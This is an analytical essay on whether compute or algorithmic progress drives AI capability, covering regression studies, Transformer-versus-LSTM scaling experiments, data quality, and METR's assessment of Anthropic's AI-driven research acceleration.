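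The slope is more useful for judging whether the developer with more compute has the better model, because neither percentage is the probability of that. Suppose OpenAI had trained a model with 1.36 times the compute of an otherwise identical one from Anthropic, matching the ratio of their capacities in 2025. If Anthropic's model scored 84.6%, OpenAI's would have scored 85.9%. The usual differences between two models from the same developer could easily outweigh that. Compute dominated the comparison of Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 because it had grown thousands of times over, but rivals at any one date are much closer in compute. A hundredfold gap would add 1.6 to the log-odds, more than any developer effect in the table.

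The researchers conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead at the frontier without better access to compute. Their results support this for developers that fall far behind in compute, but don't justify ranking the leading few companies by their number of chips.

### Reaching a fixed level with less compute

The same study also contains the best figures in favor of algorithms. Mertens and colleagues looked for the least compute a major developer had used to score 15%. The figure was initially 10^23.1 FLOP, for Google's Flan UL2. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was about 8,000-fold.

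Using less compute lowered the log-odds by 1.4, but shared methods added 0.7 and the change from Google to Nvidia added 0.8, which offset the loss. Compute therefore accounts for most of how the best models became so good, while better methods account for most of how a given ability became cheaper to achieve, which also helps to explain why prices for that ability have fallen.

A score of 15% is low, however. Nvidia also made Minitron from an existing model with 15 billion parameters, which it cut down and then distilled into the smaller version. The 10^21.4 FLOP cover only the distillation. Microsoft's high compute factor may have a similar cause, because its small Phi models were trained partly on synthetic text. Epoch AI points out that researchers usually count only the small model's compute and leave out that of the larger model used to produce it.

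### Reasoning models and other omissions

The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute the models used while reasoning. With these models included, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on training compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

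This matters more for models released after March 2025, when the data end. OpenAI's next big step, GPT-5, took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On the capability scale in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, an advance that normally took the frontier about a year. A regression in which training compute explained nearly all the differences between models would not have predicted that the model trained with less compute would score higher.

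According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. These models still need compute, but more of it goes to reinforcement learning and inference, so their success is stronger evidence against training compute as the measure of who leads than against the importance of compute in general. The analysis that explained GPT-5 also predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute again.

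The results also rest mainly on one test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, compute accounted for 75% of frontier performance at the start and 73% at the end. The gain from shared methods rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Some developers had probably focused on mathematics. Neither test covers long tasks such as building software, for which customers now pay a great deal.

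The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, where 770 entries are versions of only 211 base models. The regression can't prove that compute caused the higher scores, because a developer that increases its compute usually hires more researchers and buys better data at the same time. A fixed developer effect controls for advantages that stay constant, but not for those that grow with compute.

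### How fast methods improve

The 7.5-fold gain from shared methods took about 20 months, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, which is roughly 3.5-fold a year. The annual rate depends heavily on which models are included. It falls to about 1.6-fold a year with the coefficients for the major developers alone, and rises to about 11-fold a year with those for their larger models.

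The best-known historical estimate is similar. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and a collection of news articles. They took Hoffmann's formula and let both parts of the reducible error shrink with time:

L = E + (A/N^a) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^b) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

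Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants p and q measure how fast the error falls when a model's size and data stay the same. From these, the researchers estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The version published at NeurIPS gives about 8 months but a much wider 90% interval, from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

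Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the central estimate implies that better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 22,000. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. In a separate calculation, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement to compute and 5–40% to algorithms, so they agree with the later MIT study that compute mattered more. They warned that no pair of models in their data showed a saving close to 22,000-fold. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that much of the saving exists only at large scale.

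Their method has two other weaknesses. Better algorithms and larger training runs tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports that the researcher Parker Whitfill argued this assumption could badly distort the estimate, perhaps making the growth rate nine times too fast. Mertens and colleagues partly address this objection by estimating a separate effect for each developer, and their result for all models is still close to threefold a year.

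Newer estimates tend to be higher. The *Rosetta Stone* paper combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, an early form of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and related a model's capability to its compute:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

A rise in b means that methods have improved. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that used the same methods but different amounts of compute, and they had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, which gives a yearly gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. Using k from the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a gain of about 20-fold, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The researchers excluded distilled models from these figures.

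Scher's measure is more relevant to a developer trying to catch up. For each level of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, he tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. He calls this catch-up progress. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can distil stronger models and already know that the goal is possible.

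The individual results ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which led one critic to call the method unreliable. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures, but withdrew that point after Scher removed both and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. Other objections still apply, because newer models may be better prepared for the tests and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more at inference. Scher forecasts about 20-fold a year, which is lower than his weighted average, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 200.

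A comparison of two models shows how such extreme rates arise. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would improve more than 200 millionfold in a year. Epoch AI doubts that the gap reflects real progress in methods over that month. It looks more like a difference between the two developers, and it is far larger than the gap in capacity between OpenAI and Anthropic.

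| Estimate | Models from | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Mertens and colleagues, converted to a yearly rate | 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold | 1.6 to 11, by group of models |
| *Rosetta Stone* paper, 2025 | up to 2025 | about 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, catch-up only | 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 57-fold | 2 to 200 (his forecast) |

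*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving time with a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold a year from falling prices. The three figures nearly agree, but the post argues that they rest on quite different accounts of progress. They also aren't fully independent, because Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote the studies that produced the halving time and the price-based estimate, as well as the 809-model study. A gain of several times a year seems well supported, but the evidence can't distinguish threefold from tenfold.

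The pace may also differ between developers. The research group METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4-fold. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If the estimate is right, Anthropic gained ground in a way that a regression with one fixed effect per developer would miss.

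Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Mertens and colleagues tested this by letting the slope on compute change over time. The slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, which would mean newer methods help larger runs more, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no change.

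## Experiments on whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Other researchers have tested whether newer methods save more compute in larger training runs by training models and changing only the method. They found that the Transformer, the most valuable method of the past decade, helps more as compute grows, while most other methods help by about the same modest amount at every size. But all of these experiments used very small models.

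### Removing one innovation at a time

In an ablation, researchers replace one innovation in a working model with its older equivalent and retrain the model. They keep everything else the same, including the data, so any change in performance must come from that innovation. Researchers can't be as sure of the cause when they run a regression on finished models.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They ran ablations, starting with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replacing one part at a time. For each version, they tried several learning rates (which set the size of the adjustments during training) and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

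No single innovation halved the compute needed. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the order of the tokens, reduced it by a factor of 1.44. A newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers.

The gains also didn't multiply. Separate tests of four older parts implied a combined 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but when the researchers put all four back at once, the loss was 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Ablations can therefore exaggerate what each innovation contributed.

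The entire change from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this scale. For methods hard to test in such small models, the researchers used estimates from earlier work: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

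### How two slopes produce a growing gain

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

Ten times the compute removes 14% of an LSTM's reducible error and 19% of a Transformer's. (Hoffmann's team, with different data and a different way of splitting text, found a steeper slope.) Suppose an LSTM and a Transformer have the same loss, and the LSTM then gets ten times the compute. To match its improvement, the Transformer needs only 10^(0.067/0.093), or about 5.2, times the compute. Its advantage has therefore grown by 10/5.2, or 1.9-fold. The same thing happens at every further tenfold step:

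| Compute of the LSTM (FLOP) | Compute a Transformer needs for the same loss | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7-fold |
| 10¹⁷ | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 90-fold |
| 10²² | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340-fold |

Neither design improves between the first row and the last. If the two exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same in every row. The researchers found roughly this when they compared early and modern Transformers, whose exponents were 0.089 and 0.093.

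A study that assumes equal slopes will attribute some of the benefit of larger training runs to new inventions. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines that the field adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then did nothing but scale it up until 2025. In that case, Ho's method would still have shown steady algorithmic progress. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers.

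Chinchilla's better split between model size and data also saves more compute in larger runs, though the researchers calculated this from Hoffmann's formula rather than testing it. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023, they estimate that moving from LSTMs to early Transformers improved efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and all other changes 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and Ho's estimate is still 6.5 times larger. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, make up 88% of the combined gain when measured logarithmically.

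Algorithmic progress was much slower for developers that kept their training runs small. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold over ten years, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought from cheaper chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* used an earlier version of the study to make a similar comparison between 2017 and 2025. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers that kept up with the growth in compute, and about every 13 months for those that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from the Transformer.

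### Objections to the extrapolation

The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930, before a revision in November 2026. The total falls to 485 if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller, and rises to 35,860 if it is 25% larger.

Anson Ho, who led the work behind the 22,000-fold estimate, largely accepts that scale dependence helps to explain it. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the researchers extended the lines to 10²³, though the slopes might change in between. The test may also have been unfair to LSTMs, because AI researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly tried with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could change the LSTM's slope. They tried a two-layer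 LSTM, but it performed worse than the one-layer version at every size.

Critics on forums argued that the study had left out too many methods. One commenter on Byrnes's post listed 15 from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the study hadn't tested, and estimated that one of them, the Muon optimizer, gave about a twofold gain by itself. A member of the research team replied that the study covered only innovations up to mid-2023.

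Another objection would strengthen the case for scale dependence. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about the study, argued that a twofold gain was too low an estimate for mixture-of-experts designs. The commenter put the gain at threefold for models that use an eighth of their parameters at a time and sixfold for those that use a thirty-second. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of sevenfold and 20-fold that kept growing with compute.

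Another point in the same discussion was the small number of cases. If two changes account for nearly all the progress, the past is a poor guide to how often such changes occur or how large the next one will be.

### Methods that need scale and methods that don't

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into two types. Compute-independent innovations give similar gains at low and high compute. Compute-dependent innovations give large gains at high compute but little benefit, or even harm, at low compute.

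They first used published results to estimate the gains. The base version of the original Transformer, for example, took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match an older translation system that had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of more than 20-fold. They estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. They classed rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to make training faster and steadier, as compute-independent, with gains of only about 1.7-fold each.

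They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding different methods to a plain baseline. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. If a method reached the baseline's final loss in 25,000 steps, its compute factor was 2. A factor below 1 meant the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Type | Factor at 50 million parameters | Factor at 110 million parameters |
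|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | compute-independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

For example, multi-query attention did clear harm in the smaller model and much less in the larger one, while layer normalisation helped in both. In a Transformer, attention relates each token to the others. It normally runs as several parallel "heads", each with its own stored information about the text. In multi-query attention, the heads share much of that information, which saves memory but can make the model slightly less accurate.

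This is weak evidence that compute-dependent methods help at scale, because neither of the two methods reached a factor above 1. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods also shrank, and their combined gain fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. If that trend continued, these methods would help small developers most, but the two model sizes are too close together to show whether it would.

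The published figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both lower than the baseline's 3.542. Their factors should be at least 1 by the study's definition, but the table lists 0.96 and 0.93.

Counting FLOP also misses some of the benefits. FlashAttention does the same calculation while moving less data between parts of the chip, and it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of FLOP. Multi-query attention is mainly useful at inference. In its inventor's tests, it made one stage of producing text about 12 times as fast.

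### Better data may help small models most

Neither study tested better data experimentally. Epoch AI's suggestion that data explains most algorithmic progress draws on Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining seven training recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

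With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data helped as much as using 12 times the compute. Switching to the newer recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Here too, the gains didn't multiply, which would have given 44-fold. Using both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

Byrnes arrived at a similar split by a much rougher method. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Byrnes guessed that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (sixfold), better data (eightfold), better learning methods (fivefold) and software that uses the chips more fully (2.5-fold).

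Better data may be an exception to the rule that large developers gain most. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they can absorb only a limited amount, while large models can absorb more and may do better with a larger amount of lower-quality text. Forethought mentions a study that found that, with enough compute, not filtering the data at all works best. But Patel and Han tested only public text, mostly different selections from the same copy of the web. They didn't test synthetic text or the work of paid experts, which a rich developer can more easily afford.

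### The compute behind 36 innovations

A method that needs a lot of compute to be useful may not have needed much to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the compute used to discover 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in each series. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted how much hardware the researchers had used.

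The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at its peak speed could do that much arithmetic in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, so nobody had to train a full model to check them. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

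Developing new algorithms is taking more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the FLOP used for experiments rose 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware rose 2.1-fold. If both trends continue, a typical new method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s to develop. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more. The compute used to train leading models grew faster than the compute used for these experiments.

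Barnett examined whether a legal cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress. Either a limit of eight H100s or one equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of the innovations he studied. He concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't slow progress dramatically, because half of the innovations would still have been possible. The researchers behind the others could also have run smaller experiments, stopped failing experiments sooner or used the same chips for longer.

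That conclusion seems a little too confident. Losing half of all innovations could be serious, and a simple count gives the Transformer the same weight as a method that saves 10%. Barnett also acknowledges that he counted only published experiments. He left out failed attempts, the earlier work researchers built on and much of the later testing in larger models. He also could not include what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. His figures are therefore lower bounds on the compute researchers used, although more careful researchers might have needed less.

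### Cheap to invent, more valuable at scale

The Transformer was cheap to invent, and everyone could use it because Google published it. But it helps developers with a lot of compute most, so it made a lead in compute more valuable. By the two fitted formulas, a developer with ten times a rival's compute would have 14% less reducible error if both used LSTMs and 19% less if both used Transformers. OpenAI's 1.36-fold lead in capacity over Anthropic would give it only about 2% less error with LSTMs and 3% less with Transformers. Scale dependence therefore matters much more for a university or a small company than for the leading few developers.

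Josephson (2025), who worked with Sanderson on the experiments, puts more weight on the advantage of large developers in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. He guesses that compute-dependent methods account for about 99% of past gains. Small experiments can miss these methods, which look unpromising or even harmful at first. The flaw that Chinchilla corrected had mattered little until training runs became very large, and Byrnes points out that finding it took many expensive runs. Small experiments can also make a method look too promising. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

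All these experiments used far less compute than frontier models, which limits what they can show about the frontier. GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiment, which was larger than any in the LSTM comparison. The experiments also don't cover reinforcement learning. Forethought expects the benefits of reinforcement learning to grow with scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward success, and small models seem to stop improving earlier. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the Transformer's gains change with compute, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning.

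Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might improve itself, has argued that developers can get around the problem by extrapolating from small experiments. He noted that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though fewer developers could afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is little compute compared with training GPT-4, but it is enough to show whether a method improves with scale, and few researchers elsewhere could afford it.

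## How compute limits research inside AI companies

A leading developer tests many ideas at once, and if each trial takes hundreds of H100s, its researchers have to compete for hardware. In that case, more chips can help the company develop better algorithms, so compute and algorithms overlap as explanations of who leads. How much the extra chips help depends on whether researchers run out of chips before they run out of good ideas.

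### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI broke down the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), as percentages of each company's total.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
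| Staff | $2.9 billion, with other costs (30%) | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |

All three companies spent more on research compute than on anything else. The Chinese companies' figures come from documents they had to publish when they went public. Anthropic's are less certain because they rest on press reports of its projections.

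Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu, like OpenAI, use more of their research compute for experiments than for final training runs. It concludes that companies copying the leaders still need to run their own experiments. If they didn't, MiniMax and Zhipu could have used most of their research compute for final runs.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. In 2025, serving customers took up about 40% of compute spending. The two figures come from different accounts, but they suggest that Anthropic kept most of its new chips for research while its sales grew very quickly.

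In September 2026, Anthropic proposed regular public reporting on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimated that in the week of 13–20 July, safety work took about 6% of its research compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). METR had planned to check the split between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

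### A formula for research progress

An idea is of little use until someone has tested it, and chips are of little use to a company with no ideas to test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expresses this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Software progress, the speed at which methods improve, depends on research labour, whether human or AI, and on research compute. Doubling compute alone makes progress about 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45), and doubling labour alone makes it about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). Doubling both makes it twice as fast.

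With the same staff and ten times the compute, a developer would improve its methods 2.8 times as fast. A rival with a tenth of the compute would need about 6.6 times the labour to keep up. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic matters much less. OpenAI had 1.36 times Anthropic's capacity in 2025, but it used about half of its compute for research, while Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on research. So OpenAI's research compute was only about 1.1 times Anthropic's, which would make its progress about 5% faster.

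Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* measures labour by working speed. It defines a fourfold acceleration as one that is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Hiring four times as many people would achieve less, because a large team has to coordinate and some of its members will duplicate each other's work.

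The exponents are rough assumptions. They can be checked against company spending, since a company that spends its money well will divide it between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. Compute made up nearly three quarters of what MiniMax and Z.ai spent on research compute and staff, and at least 59% of what Anthropic spent. With exponents of 0.75 for compute and 0.25 for labour, doubling compute would make progress 1.68 times as fast, and doubling labour would make it 1.19 times as fast. This check is also crude, because final training runs inflate the compute figure and people who do no research inflate the staff figure.

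The form of the formula matters even more than its exponents. In Greenblatt's version, enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute. Economists use a more general formula when they don't want to assume this:

software progress ∝ (0.55 × L^r + 0.45 × C^r)^(1/r)

Here L and C are multiples of their present levels. The constant r sets how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 1 gives Greenblatt's formula. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The table shows how many times as fast progress becomes when only one input grows:

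| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35 | 3.9 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, unlimited labour would make research only 2.2 times as fast without more compute. A shortage of compute would therefore soon limit progress at a company with brilliant researchers but few chips.

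Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from data on four leading AI developers between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, labour and compute replaced each other easily. Their second model accounted for the growing size of frontier models, which means a realistic experiment needs more compute each year. In that model, labour and compute were complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other.

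The second model better fits the evidence that small experiments can mislead, but the data can't show which model is right because they cover only four companies, whose staff and compute mostly grew together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says experts disagree wildly about whether a shortage of compute would stop AI systems from rapidly improving themselves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

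The closest outside look at research in a leading company is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free use of the companies' models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

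METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

The result depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

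METR called its 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration substantially uncertain, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. The evidence Anthropic removed included METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to judge how far compute limits the company's research. Anthropic told METR it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks its rivals don't know everything it does.

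Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. A model's capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to provide all of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the secret evidence.

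Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 576-fold (24²) a year. Compute would still grow only fourfold, so methods would have to improve 144-fold, which is 2.8 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, which gives each an exponent of 0.5. If compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in methods, or four- to ninefold. Greenblatt's exponents give about 3.5 to 7.4. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her guess to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the agreement with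 Cotra's guess may be a coincidence. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much of the acceleration came from compute

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic sped up but disputes the credit given to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute available for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly had many more ideas to test would want more compute for experiments.

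By Greenblatt's formula, the benefit of one more unit of compute is proportional to (L/C)^0.55, where L is labour and C is compute. If AI makes labour K times as productive, extra compute becomes more valuable, and the company should add it until L/C returns to its old level, which takes K times the original compute. Progress is then multiplied by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. On a log scale, AI supplies 55% of the gain and the extra compute 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same way gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute, and leaves 20% unexplained.

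Some of METR's interviews fit this account. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". The quotations appear in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. METR also expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the following year. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can keep buying more.

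His main assumption is that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last. In practice, a company that wants many more chips at short notice may have to pay more for them or take them from paying customers. Suppose it therefore increases research compute only by K^x, where x is less than 1. AI's share of the combined gain is then:

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45x)

This reaches 80% when x is about 0.31, so Anthropic would have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. That would be the best choice only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Tadepalli finds this implausible because leading developers think constantly about how to allocate their compute.

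Anthropic's spending gives Tadepalli's argument less support than one might expect. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and about $6.8 billion in 2025, roughly fourfold growth a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The old trend would have put that figure at about $8 billion, so spending was only about a fifth above trend, whereas a doubling of researchers' productivity should have raised it to twice the trend. This can't refute Tadepalli, because Anthropic also seems to have moved some compute from customers to research, and the figures come from different accounts. But it suggests that the company was far from having made the full adjustment.

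Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If the extra experiments became worth running only because AI could write and manage them, METR could reasonably credit AI with their results. But a developer with the same AI and no spare compute could not have run them. The distinction also affects Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra summarises it, one threshold applies when progress has doubled and AI, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is plausibly the cause.

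### Getting more from the same chips

A developer can also get more from its chips by choosing experiments well, a skill researchers call taste. A team that learned as much from one experiment as its rival did from two would in effect have twice the research compute. By Greenblatt's formula, it would progress about 1.37 times as fast, a much larger gain than OpenAI would get from its advantage in research compute over Anthropic.

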